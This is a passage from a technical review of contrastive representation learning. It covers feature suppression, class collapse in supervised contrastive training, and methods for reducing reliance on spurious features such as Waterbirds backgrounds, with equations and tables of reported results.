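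Zhang and colleagues applied their staged training to CLIP and tested it on MMVP, a benchmark of image pairs that CLIP represents almost identically even though they visibly differ, for example in the direction a rabbit is facing. Average accuracy rose from 20.0% to 32.6%, but accuracy on orientation fell from 26.7% to 6.7%. The scores for each type of difference are multiples of about 6.7 points, so each type probably has only 15 test items. Training on a further 12 million captioned images may also explain some of the gain. A low score on MMVP does not prove that CLIP's encoder had suppressed the feature, because a linear probe can sometimes recover information that caption matching misses, as Koishigarina and colleagues found with coloured objects.

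### From synthetic tests to photographs

The clearest demonstrations of suppression use artificial images. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026), a study of audio embeddings, points out that the founding experiments all manipulated the inputs, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that many of their datasets are not fully realistic. The integers in RandBit are an extreme case because they identify an image almost uniquely and augmentation never changes them. Features in Trifeature are independent of each other, but features in photographs are often correlated, so an encoder that learns a photograph's background also learns something about which animals are likely to be in it.

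In ordinary photographs, however, colour crowds out object class when augmentation leaves the colour intact. Li and colleagues trained encoders on ImageNet with different sets of augmentations and measured linear-probe accuracy.

| Augmentations | SimCLR | MoCo | Contrastive loss and inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 67.9% | 71.1% | 71.0% |
| All except colour distortion | 45.7% | 60.4% | 65.9% |
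| Crops only | 40.3% | 59.0% | 64.1% |

SimCLR lost 27.6 points of accuracy when cropping was the only augmentation, while SimCLR with inpainting lost 6.9. Inpainting alone reached at most 43.7%, so reconstruction cannot replace the contrastive loss. But with all the augmentations, adding inpainting to the contrastive loss did not improve accuracy. The usual augmentations seem to remove most of the suppression that reconstruction could correct, at least for recognising ImageNet's classes.

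They may not do so for other properties of an image. On photographs of faces, a linear classifier on SimCLR's features identified gender with 78.1% accuracy, barely more than the 76.8% from a network trained only to recognise ethnicity. Adding inpainting raised gender accuracy to 87.2% and barely changed accuracy on ethnicity. For locating people's joints in photographs, the average score was 65.1 with inpainting, compared with 61.4 for the best contrastive method.

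These results all come from frozen encoders, and fine-tuning removed most of the differences. After fine-tuning, the best contrastive methods scored 87.2 at locating joints, compared with 87.8 with inpainting. Even on the artificial digits, SimCLR's accuracy rose from 14.9% to 92.4%, compared with 93.3% for the version with inpainting. With enough labels, an encoder can relearn a feature that contrastive training suppressed, so suppression does the most harm when the encoder stays frozen.

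## Why training with class labels can erase finer distinctions

Class labels can reduce feature suppression, because an encoder that has to bring all photographs of dogs together cannot rely on a carpet that appears in only one of them. But the labels give it no reason to distinguish one breed of dog from another, and supervised contrastive training can remove such distinctions, a loss of subclasses called class collapse.

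### Why the loss merges each class

For an anchor $i$ with a set of positives $P$, the supervised contrastive loss of Khosla and colleagues can be written as the sum of two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\frac{s_{ip}}{\tau} + \log\sum_{a\neq i} e^{s_{ia}/\tau}$$

The first term pulls each positive towards the anchor with weight $1/|P|$. The second pushes every other example in the batch, including the positives, away from the anchor with a weight equal to that example's softmax probability. The positives' probabilities add up to less than 1 because the negatives have some of the probability, so on average the pull on the positives is stronger than the push.

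A short calculation gives the arrangement with the lowest loss. Let $a$ be the anchor's average similarity to its positives and $b$ its average similarity to the $N$ negatives. The exponential function is convex, so replacing every similarity by its group's average can only lower the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_i \geq \log\big(|P| + N e^{(b-a)/\tau}\big)$$

This bound is lowest when $a$ is as high as possible and $b$ is as low as possible. $a$ is at most 1, which requires every positive to have the same vector as the anchor. With $m$ equally common classes, $b$ cannot average less than $-1/(m-1)$, which it reaches when the classes sit at the corners of a regular simplex, a shape whose corners are all equally far apart (an equilateral triangle for three classes, a tetrahedron for four). An encoder can meet both conditions at once, and its loss then equals the bound, so at the minimum all training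 images of a class share one point.

Graf, Hofer and colleagues (2021) prove this result in *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning* and show that cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, has its minimum at the same arrangement. They also find that networks reach it in practice.

### Collapse on training images and on new images

A network can give all the training images of a class the same representation and still separate the subclasses of new images. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (Xue, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines class collapse as occurring when no linear classifier can predict the subclass of new images from their representations better than guessing.

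Neural collapse is a related pattern in networks trained with labels. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, list its four properties:

- The features of each class concentrate around their mean.
- The class means form a regular simplex.
- The final layer's weights line up with the class means.
- The network in effect assigns each image to the class with the nearest mean.

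Neural collapse on the training images does not imply class collapse at test time. Xue and colleagues cite evidence that neural collapse on training images and on test images can even be inversely correlated.

Accuracy on the labelled classes cannot reveal class collapse either. The guarantee in Wang and colleagues' bound improves when images of the same class are closer together. It covers only the labelled classes, so losing every distinction between subclasses does not weaken it.

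### A model with a class feature and a subclass feature

Xue and colleagues study which features survive in a simple model of the data:

$$x = y\,\phi_1 v_1 + (y_{\text{sub}}\,\phi_2 + \mu)\,v_2 + \rho\,\phi_k v_k + \xi$$

The vectors $v_1, v_2, \dots$ are perpendicular directions, and $y$, $y_{\text{sub}}$ and $\rho$ are each +1 or −1 at random. In the paper's example, $y$ separates dogs from cats and $y_{\text{sub}}$ separates fluffy animals from the rest. Each image also has one irrelevant feature chosen at random from several, such as a background of grass or forest. The constants $\phi$ set the strength of each feature, $\mu$ is the average of the subclass feature, and $\xi$ is noise. Augmentation replaces the noise and leaves the features unchanged.

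The encoder is linear, $f(x) = Wx + b$, and keeps the subclass feature if $Wv_2$ is not zero. Xue and colleagues use the spectral contrastive loss, with positives drawn from the anchor's class. Every encoder that minimises this loss merges the training images of each class. For $\mu = 0$, they prove two further results:

- Some minimisers keep the subclass feature, and a linear classifier can then identify the subclass of almost every new image.
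- The minimum-norm minimiser, which has the smallest sum of squared weights, loses the subclass feature completely.

An encoder can keep the subclass feature by memorising noise. The model has far more dimensions than training views, so each view almost certainly has its own noise direction. Suppose that $\phi_2$ and the size of the noise are both 1. One output of the encoder can put a weight of 1 on fluffiness and a weight of +1 or −1 on each view's noise direction to cancel the fluffiness in that view. The output is then zero for every training view and does not affect the loss. A new image has different noise, which does not cancel its fluffiness.

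With 5,000 training views, these weights add 5,001 to the sum of squares. Dropping fluffiness adds nothing, so the minimum-norm solution drops it. The encoder that keeps the subclasses is strange, and training seems unlikely to find it, but its existence proves that the loss alone does not force class collapse at test time.

If $\mu$ is not zero, the minimum-norm solution keeps a trace of the subclass feature, but this trace shrinks as the number of training views grows. More data of the same kind would therefore make the collapse more complete.

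### Learning subclasses and then forgetting them

Gradient descent can learn the subclass feature before it reaches the collapsed solution. Xue and colleagues prove that this happens early in training if $1 + \mu^2 > \phi_1^2$. In their example, a nonzero $\mu$ means that the average dog and the average cat are both somewhat fluffy. Training first strengthens whatever the class averages have most strongly in common. This includes fluffiness, so the encoder also begins to separate fluffy animals from the others.

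Later in training, a second part of the gradient becomes important. It weakens directions in which individual images vary more than the class averages do. It therefore weakens fluffiness, which varies within each class, without weakening the class feature. In a simulation, the weight on the subclass feature peaked almost exactly when the two parts of the gradient became equally large, and then fell.

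Xue and colleagues found similar behaviour in a deep network. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 broader groups, using only the 20 group labels and Khosla and colleagues' loss. At intervals they trained a linear classifier to predict all 100 classes from the representations. Accuracy on the 100 classes rose for about 200 epochs, with some classes reaching about 80%, and then declined, while accuracy on the 20 groups did not fall.

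After 1,000 epochs, supervised contrastive training gave 26.1% accuracy on the 100 classes. A classifier that always identified the correct group and picked at random among its five classes would score 20%, so the network had lost most, but not all, of the finer distinctions.

Xue and colleagues conjecture that simplicity bias causes the forgetting. The table separates this conjecture from what they proved or observed.

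| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Every minimiser merges the training images of a class | Proved for the linear model |
| Some minimisers keep the subclasses on new images | Proved for the linear model |
| The minimum-norm minimiser loses them | Proved for the linear model |
| Gradient descent learns subclasses early | Proved for the linear model if $1+\mu^2>\phi_1^2$; observed in a ResNet-18 |
| Gradient descent later forgets them | Observed in simulations and a ResNet-18 |
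| Simplicity bias causes the forgetting | Conjecture |

Proving the conjecture would require showing that gradient descent leads to the minimum-norm solution, or to another solution that loses the subclasses. Minimising the contrastive loss in this model is a form of matrix factorisation, and researchers disagree about whether gradient descent on such problems favours a small norm or a low rank.

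The choice of optimiser may matter too. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) proves that, on a synthetic classification task, two-layer networks trained by gradient descent learn a linear boundary, while those trained with Adam, a popular alternative, learn more varied features. Xue and colleagues trained their ResNets with stochastic gradient descent and momentum. *The Rich and the Simple* did not study contrastive losses, so it would be useful to repeat the CIFAR-100 experiment with Adam to test whether the optimiser matters there.

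*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) describes ordinary supervised learning as a trade-off between a function's complexity and how well it predicts the data. On this account, more data can justify a more complex feature because the feature then improves more predictions. If this also holds for contrastive training, adding images with the same broad labels would not lead a model to learn a feature that distinguishes subclasses, since that feature does not help predict the broad labels.

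### The same bias in training without labels

Xue and colleagues use the same model to explain feature suppression in unsupervised training. If the representation has too few dimensions for all the features, many selections of features give the same loss. The minimum-norm solution keeps the features with the highest variance, because they need the smallest weights. Ignoring noise, a feature with variance $s^2$ needs a squared weight of $1/s^2$.

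Suppose there are four features: a class feature with variance 0.25, a subclass feature with variance 0.8, and two irrelevant features with variances 0.6 and 0.5. The encoder's constant term acts as a fifth feature of size 1. The table shows which features the minimum-norm solution keeps at three embedding sizes (numbers of output dimensions).

| Feature | Variance | Squared weight | Size 3 | Size 4 | Size 5 |
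|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Subclass | 0.8 | 1.25 | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Irrelevant A | 0.6 | 1.67 | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Irrelevant B | 0.5 | 2 | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| Class | 0.25 | 4 | Lost | Lost | Kept |

At size 3, replacing irrelevant feature A with the class feature would leave the loss unchanged but raise the sum of squared weights from 3.92 to 6.25. In simulations of the linear model trained with gradient descent, the encoder lost the class feature once a competing irrelevant feature had a higher variance, as the theorem predicts.

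A second theorem describes a case where a larger embedding does not help. The data has so many irrelevant features that each training image almost certainly has one that no other image shares. If augmentation slightly disturbs the class and subclass features but leaves the irrelevant ones intact, the minimum-norm solution loses the class feature at any embedding size. For example, if every dog in the training set lies on a different carpet and augmentation never changes the carpet, the carpet identifies each photograph more reliably than the dog does.

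This matches Li and colleagues' experiments with digits over background objects, in which larger embeddings failed. The remedy in such cases is to disrupt the irrelevant features, for example by distorting colour.

### Wider networks

Xue and colleagues tested the effect of embedding size by varying the width of a ResNet-18 trained without labels. They used RandBit images, which carry random bits in an extra channel, with two bits for CIFAR-10 and one for CIFAR-100. In CIFAR-10, the broad classes were vehicles and animals, and the subclasses were the ten original classes.

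| Width | CIFAR-10 subclasses | CIFAR-10 broad classes | CIFAR-100 subclasses | CIFAR-100 broad classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34.4% | 86.7% | 11.7% | 23.5% |
| 64 | 72.0% | 96.8% | 34.1% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 76.7% | 97.7% | 38.5% | 57.4% |

Widening the whole network increases its capacity as well as its embedding size. When Xue and colleagues widened only the last block of the narrowest network, by a factor of 16, subclass accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 34.4% to 58.1%. This suggests that embedding size accounts for much of the improvement from widening, although a wider last block also has more capacity. The CIFAR comparisons don't include the same networks trained without random bits, so some of the gain may be unrelated to suppression.

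Wu and colleagues describe a separate problem, dimensional collapse, in which the representations occupy only part of the embedding space, so an encoder with 512 outputs may use far fewer than 512 dimensions.

### Combining supervised and unsupervised losses

A joint loss gives weight $1-\alpha$ to the supervised contrastive loss and weight $\alpha$ to the unsupervised one. In the linear model, the supervised part ensures that the embedding keeps the constant and the class feature, and the remaining dimensions go to the other features in order of decreasing variance. In the example with four features, an embedding of size 3 would keep the constant, the class and the subclass. It would keep the subclass only because the subclass has high variance. If the subclass were the feature with variance 0.5, the embedding would need five dimensions to keep it.

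Xue and colleagues found that the joint loss helped on three datasets. They set $\alpha$ to 0.2 for CIFAR-100, with and without random bits, and to 0.5 for MNIST.

| Training | CIFAR-100, subclasses | CIFAR-100 RandBit, subclasses | CIFAR-100 RandBit, broad classes | MNIST RandBit, digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 26.1% | 28.1% | 61.1% | – |
| Unsupervised | – | 34.1% | 52.3% | 61.2% |
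| Joint | 41.4% | 35.7% | 63.9% | 79.4% |

On CIFAR-100 RandBit, the joint loss beat unsupervised training by only 1.6 points on subclasses, but by 11.6 points on the broad classes.

Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, object that the spectral loss is rarely used in practice. They analyse a joint loss based on InfoNCE and find exactly when its minimum avoids collapse on the training images. With $m$ classes of $n$ images each, the condition is

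$$\alpha > \frac{mn-1+E}{mn-n+nE}, \qquad E = e^{\,m/((m-1)\tau)}$$

For ten classes of 200 images, preventing complete collapse requires $\alpha$ to exceed about 0.80 at a temperature of 0.9, 0.55 at 0.5, and only 0.005 at 0.1. A small unsupervised share is therefore enough at the low temperatures common in practice. The within-class variance of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 closely matched the theory.

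Lee and colleagues also trained ResNet-50s on a 100-class subset of ImageNet at a temperature of 0.1, then ran linear probes on 11 other datasets.

| Unsupervised share $\alpha$ | Within-class variance | Average accuracy | Bird species | Dog breeds | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.014 | 68.0% | 36.1% | 62.0% | 58.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.133 | 69.1% | 38.5% | 62.8% | 60.4% |
| 0.8 | 0.325 | 68.4% | 36.5% | 60.7% | 62.7% |
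| 1 | 0.830 | 63.1% | 30.4% | 46.2% | 62.0% |

The best mixture beat purely supervised training by only 1.1 points on average, whereas the joint loss gained 15.3 points on CIFAR-100 subclasses. The classes in the ImageNet subset are narrower than the 20 groups in CIFAR-100, so there were probably fewer distinctions within each class to lose. Lee and colleagues also measured the variance at the output of the projection head but ran the probes on the layer before it, which may have kept distinctions that the head removed.

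### Spread alone is not enough

An encoder can spread out the images within a class without separating its subclasses. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Perfectly Balanced* that swapping the vectors of images within a class can leave the loss unchanged. One encoder may place fluffy dogs together, while another with the same spread mixes them with the other dogs. This applies Saunshi and colleagues' argument about shuffled encoders within each class. In one comparison, two representations that both had within-class spread differed by 35.4 points on subclass classification.

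Their method therefore adds an InfoNCE loss and an autoencoder to supervised contrastive training. The loss uses negatives only from the anchor's class, which spreads the class out. The autoencoder preserves details that the labels don't capture. Across five datasets, the two additions raised subclass accuracy by an average of 11.1 points over supervised contrastive training.

Lee and colleagues recommend ordinary InfoNCE over the within-class loss, because one arrangement that minimises the within-class loss places images of the same class farther apart than images of different classes. This criticism applies only when the within-class loss is used by itself, because adding a supervised loss still pulls each class together.

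*Variational Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) uses a different method to control the spread of each class. The method reached 79.36% accuracy on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and improved few-shot learning, in which a classifier has only a few labelled examples. ImageNet accuracy does not measure how well the method preserves subclasses, because a classifier can identify the class correctly even when its features no longer distinguish the subclasses.

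### Consequences for transfer and distribution shift

Lost distinctions matter most when someone reuses a frozen encoder for a finer task. If the encoder gives all the subclasses the same vector, a linear classifier cannot separate them, even when it is trained on subclass labels. Chen and colleagues prove in *Perfectly Balanced* that the subclass error of such a collapsed encoder approaches its maximum as the amount of data grows, counting as an error any prediction that does not favour the correct subclass by a set margin.

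Under a distribution shift, a subclass that was rare in training may become common. A classifier can have high average accuracy and still fail on that subclass, and a collapsed representation makes such failures hard to find and correct. The method in *Perfectly Balanced* identified low-accuracy groups 7.7 points better than earlier work. It also raised accuracy on the worst group by 4.7 points across three datasets.

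Collapse can also help a network detect images from unfamiliar classes. In a network trained on 100 ImageNet classes, Harun and colleagues found that layers with stronger neural collapse were better at this detection (a correlation of 0.77) but worse for transfer, meaning as a basis for learning to classify the new classes (−0.60). These correlations compare layers at different depths, so other differences between early and late layers may contribute. They propose keeping the encoder's features varied and making only a later projector collapse, which improved both detection and transfer.

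Where finer labels exist, training on them is the most direct remedy. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) shows that the cross-entropy loss for fine classes equals the loss for broad classes plus a term that penalises confusion between fine classes within the same broad class. Training on fine labels therefore still optimises the broad task, and it can improve accuracy on that task when the boundaries between fine classes largely coincide with the boundaries between broad classes.

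## Spurious features in contrastive representations and pairs chosen to remove them

Suppression and class collapse remove useful information from a representation. Even when that information is present, a classifier can fail because it relies on a spurious feature, whose correlation with the label does not hold under the distribution shift being studied.

The same feature can be spurious for one label or shift and useful for another. Water in the background is spurious if a classifier has to recognise ducks wherever they appear, but not if it has to recognise lakes. Even for ducks, water remains a useful clue if every new photograph shows birds in their usual habitats. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) defines a spurious feature slightly differently, as one that predicts the label without being causally related to it.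 By that definition, water is spurious for ducks even when relying on it does no harm.

### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Much of the research uses Waterbirds, a dataset of cut-out birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. About 95% of the training birds have the matching background, but in the test set half the birds of each type appear on each background.

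A group is a combination of a label and a spurious attribute, so Waterbirds has four groups. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 that Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) trained for *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*

| Group | Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | 99.6% |
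| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 | 86.5% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 | 72.9% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 | 96.5% |

The training sizes come from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022), whose text swaps the two bird types. The test sizes come from *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026). In the training set, 85% of the birds on water are waterbirds, compared with 2% of those on land. In the test set, waterbirds make up 22% of the birds on each background, so the background gives no information about the type of bird.

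Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy, which *NeuronTune* (2025) writes as

$$\mathrm{WGA}(f) = \min_{g}\ \mathrm{Acc}(f, \mathcal{D}_g)$$

where $\mathcal{D}_g$ is the set of test images in group $g$. Here it is 72.9%. Average accuracy depends on how common each group is. Weighting the four accuracies by the test sizes gives 91.2%, and weighting them by the training sizes gives 98.1%. Both conventions appear in the literature, so averages from different papers are often not comparable.

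A network can learn about birds and still have low worst-group accuracy. Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on several versions of Waterbirds, then tested them on ordinary test images and on the same birds on a plain grey background.

| Training images | Worst group, ordinary backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Backgrounds balanced | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% matching | 73.8% | 93.7% |
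| 100% matching | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey background only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without any birds on mismatched backgrounds could classify birds well once the background was removed. If it had suppressed the bird features, removing the background would not have helped. However, these networks started from ImageNet weights, and ImageNet has many bird classes, so they may have learned many bird features before they were trained on Waterbirds.

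The network in the last row was trained only on grey backgrounds, so it cannot have learned that water goes with waterbirds. Yet it did about as badly on ordinary test images as the network trained on 95% matching backgrounds. Unfamiliar or cluttered backgrounds can cause errors without any spurious correlation, so low worst-group accuracy alone does not show that a network has learned one.

### Why ordinary views preserve the background

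Contrastive training without labels cannot identify which features will later turn out to be spurious. Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Views Can Be Deceiving* (2024) that the usual augmentations favour the background. Both views come from the same photograph, so they nearly always share a background. If the photograph shows a bird on a lake, a crop can remove most of the bird, but no crop or flip can replace the lake with a forest.

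Their argument uses the augmentation graph of HaoChen and colleagues, in which the weight of the edge between two views is the probability that one image produces both. Spurious connectivity is the average weight between groups that share a background but differ in bird type, and invariant connectivity is the average weight between groups that share a bird type but differ in background.

In a simplified graph with four equal groups, let $s$ be the spurious connectivity, $i$ the invariant connectivity, $o$ the weight between groups that differ in both respects, and $r$ the weight within a group. The eigenvalues for the two features are

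$$\lambda_{\text{background}} = r + s - i - o, \qquad \lambda_{\text{bird}} = r + i - s - o$$

The spectral contrastive loss gives each feature a strength equal to the square root of its eigenvalue. The background's eigenvalue minus the bird's is $2(s-i)$, so the background is the stronger feature whenever spurious connectivity $s$ exceeds invariant connectivity $i$. For example, relative weights of $r=10$, $s=4$, $i=2$ and $o=1$ give eigenvalues of 11 for the background and 7 for the bird.

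Hamidieh and colleagues conclude that a linear classifier with the largest possible margin will follow the background, even if all four groups were equally common in pre-training. But the representation in the example contains both features, so a classifier trained on labels from all four groups can separate the birds perfectly.

The prediction does hold if the labelled images come only from the two matching groups. The classifier then weights each feature by its strength, so it gives a waterbird on land a score proportional to 7 − 11 and labels it a landbird. The bird feature can also disappear if the encoder has too few dimensions, as in feature suppression.

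To estimate connectivity on real datasets, Hamidieh and colleagues trained linear classifiers on CLIP features to distinguish pairs of groups, then measured the classifiers' error on augmented images. In CelebA, where the label is hair colour, the spurious feature is gender. In coloured MNIST it is the digit's colour, and in MetaShift it is whether the cat or dog is indoors or outdoors.

| Dataset | Spurious connectivity | Invariant connectivity | Both differ |
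|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 31.6% | 8.3% | 6.8% |
| Waterbirds | 25.3% | 11.2% | 7.8% |
| MetaShift | 16.3% | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| CelebA | 10.4% | 3.7% | 2.8% |

Spurious connectivity was higher on all four, but the error rates also depend on how hard each distinction is. Bird types may be harder to tell apart than lakes and forests even in unaltered images.

Balancing the groups during pre-training by repeating images from the rare groups did not reliably help. It raised worst-group accuracy by 4.1 points on CelebA but lowered it by 19.4 points on a version of CIFAR-10 with spurious coloured lines. This fits the theory, in which connectivity depends on the augmentations rather than on group sizes, although training repeatedly on a few images can also lower accuracy.

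### Pruning the late layers

Hamidieh and colleagues propose LateTVG, which changes the views inside the network instead of the images. At each step, the ordinary encoder processes one view, and a copy with the smallest weights in its last few layers set to zero processes the other. Training pulls the two outputs together, so the encoder learns features that remain after this pruning.

The method relies on the conjectures that spurious features depend heavily on the last layers and that pruning disturbs the representations of rare groups most, which makes training concentrate on those groups. It needs no labels during pre-training.

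The main experiments used SimSiam, which uses no negative pairs. The table gives worst-group accuracy for linear probes. The first three columns of figures are for encoders trained on the dataset itself. The LateTVG figures are averages over the five best pruning settings.

| Dataset | SimSiam | With LateTVG | Supervised | SimSiam trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 77.5% | 81.8% | 81.7% | 84.4% |
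| Coloured MNIST | 80.7% | 77.2% | 94.9% | 86.4% |
| MetaShift | 42.3% | 60.3% | 83.5% | 69.5% |
| CIFAR-10 with lines | 43.4% | 54.6% | 79.6% | – |
| Waterbirds | 48.3% | 51.9% | 41.1% | 79.3% |

(Hamidieh and colleagues also report results for the single best setting, but some of these cannot be right. On MetaShift, for example, the worst group scores 79.6% and the average is 70.1%.)

The Waterbirds result is not very informative about spurious features. SimSiam's average accuracy there was 50.7%, about the same as guessing, so the encoder learned almost nothing about bird types from fewer than 5,000 images. MetaShift is a better test because the supervised encoder shows that its images contain enough information. LateTVG gained 18 points there, but ordinary SimSiam trained on ImageNet did better on every dataset where both have results.

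Another experiment used photographs from 15 ImageNet classes with strong spurious cues. An encoder that recognises the objects should lose accuracy when they are greyed out. In the pruning setting with the largest effect, accuracy on photographs with greyed-out objects fell from 61.6% to 50.7%, but accuracy on intact photographs fell by almost the same amount, from 79.5% to 68.4%. Most of that change was probably a general loss of accuracy. Another setting gave more favourable results, with accuracy falling by 6.0 points on photographs whose objects were replaced by background tiles and by only 1.5 points on intact ones.

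### Correct-n-Contrast

When class labels are available, they can help to identify the spurious feature. An ordinary classifier trained on Waterbirds often mistakes a waterbird on land for a landbird, so its errors reveal something about the background. Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-n-Contrast*, use these errors to choose pairs:

1. Train an ordinary classifier with strong regularisation or early stopping, so that it does not simply memorise the labels.
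2. Record its prediction for each training image. Clustering the outputs of its last hidden layer, with one cluster per class, works better than using the predicted classes directly.
3. For each anchor, choose positives from the same class with a different prediction, and negatives from other classes with the same prediction.
4. Train a second network on a weighted sum of the supervised contrastive loss for these pairs and cross-entropy.

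If the anchor is a duck on a lake, its positives are mostly waterbirds on land and its negatives are mostly landbirds on water. The anchor's background mostly matches those of its negatives, so the network has to use the bird to match the anchor to its positives.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound on the gap between the worst-group loss and the average loss within a class:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{worst}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{avg}} \leq B C_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + \max_g C_2\sqrt{\frac{8\ln(k/\delta)}{n_g}}$$

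$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ is the largest average distance between the representations of two groups in the class. $B$ limits the weights of the last layer, $C_1$ limits how fast the loss can change, and $C_2$ is the largest possible loss. The class has $k$ groups, $n_g$ is the number of training images in group $g$, and the bound holds with probability $1-\delta$.

Bringing the groups together lowers the first term, but the second can still be large. For the 56 waterbirds on land, with $\delta = 0.05$, the second term is 0.73 times the largest possible loss. The theorem therefore supports the idea behind the method but guarantees little on Waterbirds.

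The table compares worst-group accuracies. Just Train Twice trains one network, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. Group DRO uses true group labels to minimise the loss on the worst group.

| Training | Coloured MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 62.6% | 47.7% |
| Supervised contrastive, pairs chosen by class only | – | 62.3% | 61.5% |
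| Just Train Twice | 74.5% | 83.8% | 81.5% |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 77.4% | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Correct-n-Contrast, true attribute labels | 80.6% | 90.1% | 89.2% |
| Group DRO | 78.5% | 89.9% | 88.9% |

The gain comes from the choice of pairs, since supervised contrastive training with ordinary pairs did no better on Waterbirds than ordinary training. Choosing negatives by class alone gave 82.2% on that dataset, and choosing them by prediction alone gave 86.1%. The representation's estimated information about the background fell from 0.484 with ordinary pairs to 0.002 with the full method, while its information about the bird barely changed.

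Average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 90.9% on Waterbirds and from 94.9% to 89.9% on CelebA. On a dataset of toxic comments, the method's worst-group accuracy was 68.9%, slightly below Just Train Twice's 69.3%. Its average accuracy on that dataset was more than 10 points lower than with ordinary training.

The method depends on the first model making errors because it relies on the spurious feature. On Waterbirds, the first model's predictions matched the background 94.7% of the time, but this is weak evidence of such reliance, because a model that classified every training bird correctly would match the background 95% of the time. That model would also supply no positives, since no two birds of the same type would have different predictions. The 84.0% match with gender on CelebA is better evidence, because hair colour predicts gender much less well than bird type predicts background.

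Errors in the inferred attribute made little difference on those two datasets, where true labels improved the result by 1.6 and 0.4 points. On coloured MNIST, Zhang and colleagues replaced some of the true colour labels at random. Worst-group accuracy fell from 80.6% to 76.5% with 1% replaced, to 61.3% with 10%, and to 53.2% with 25%. Only 0.5% of these digits break the colour pattern, so even 1% of random errors can create more false exceptions than there are real ones. Just Train Twice was more sensitive, and its accuracy fell to 43.6% with 25% replaced.

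### Negatives without objects

Negatives can also target a particular feature without class labels. Ge, Mishra and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Contrastive Learning Using Negative Samples with Diminished Semantics*, cut random patches from an image and tile them into a new one. The result keeps the fur and colours of a dog but not its shape. They add it to the InfoNCE denominator as an extra negative for the original image, with the term

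$$\exp(\alpha\, s_{\text{patch}}/\tau)$$

where $s_{\text{patch}}$ is its similarity to the anchor. With $\alpha = 2$, a tiled image with a similarity of 0.3 counts as much as an ordinary negative with a similarity of 0.6. Tiled images are hard negatives to begin with: in an ordinary MoCo-v2 encoder, their average similarity to the original was 0.30, compared with almost zero for other images.

The table gives accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet and on shifted versions of the same classes.

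| Training | Ordinary images | Sketches | Renditions | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v2 | 77.9% | 28.2% | 32.9% | 43.1% |
| With tiled negatives, $\alpha = 2$ | 79.4% | 31.8% | 34.8% | 45.1% |
| With tiled negatives, $\alpha = 3$ | 75.6% | 34.0% | 36.9% | 44.5% |

On the full ImageNet, the gains on sketches and renditions were about one point, based on single runs. Tiled negatives helped more when training omitted colour jitter, which left colour available as a shortcut. In that setting, they raised accuracy on the 100 classes from 70.4% to 76.4%.

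However, texture is not always spurious. At $\alpha = 3$, accuracy in identifying dog breeds fell from 72.9% to 67.6%, while accuracy in recognising that an image shows a dog hardly changed. Ge and colleagues did not measure worst-group accuracy, so their results do not show whether tiled negatives reduce reliance on the background.

### A temperature for each pair

If the training images come from several known sources, or domains, the differences between domains are often spurious. In *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control*, Lewis, Picard and colleagues (2026) push images from the same domain apart more strongly. For example, a network cannot separate two red digits by their colour, so it has to use their shape.

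A separate classifier estimates the probability $w_{ij}$ that anchor $i$ and negative $j$ come from the same domain. With $N_D$ domains, the temperature for that pair is

$$\tau_{ij} = \max\Big(\tau_\alpha + \tau_\beta\big(\tfrac{1}{N_D} - w_{ij}\big),\ \tau_{\min}\Big)$$

Suppose there are two domains and both $\tau_\alpha$ and $\tau_\beta$ are 0.1. The temperature is 0.05 for a pair certain to share a domain and 0.15 for a pair certain not to. If both pairs have a similarity of 0.5, the same-domain negative has about 790 times as much weight in the loss as the cross-domain one. If the encoder discards all domain information, $w_{ij}$ becomes $1/N_D$ and every pair returns to the ordinary temperature.

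Lewis and colleagues tested this by training linear probes on 1% of the labels to distinguish handwritten 3s from 5s. The training digits were mostly red or blue, depending on the domain, and the test digits were green.

| Method | Accuracy on green digits | Accuracy at identifying the training domain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contrastive training | 78.4% | 68.8% |
| Negatives from the same domain only | 72.8% | 49.6% |
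| Domain-aware temperature | 81.9% | 52.0% |
| Ordinary training with colour jitter | 97.8% | 49.0% |

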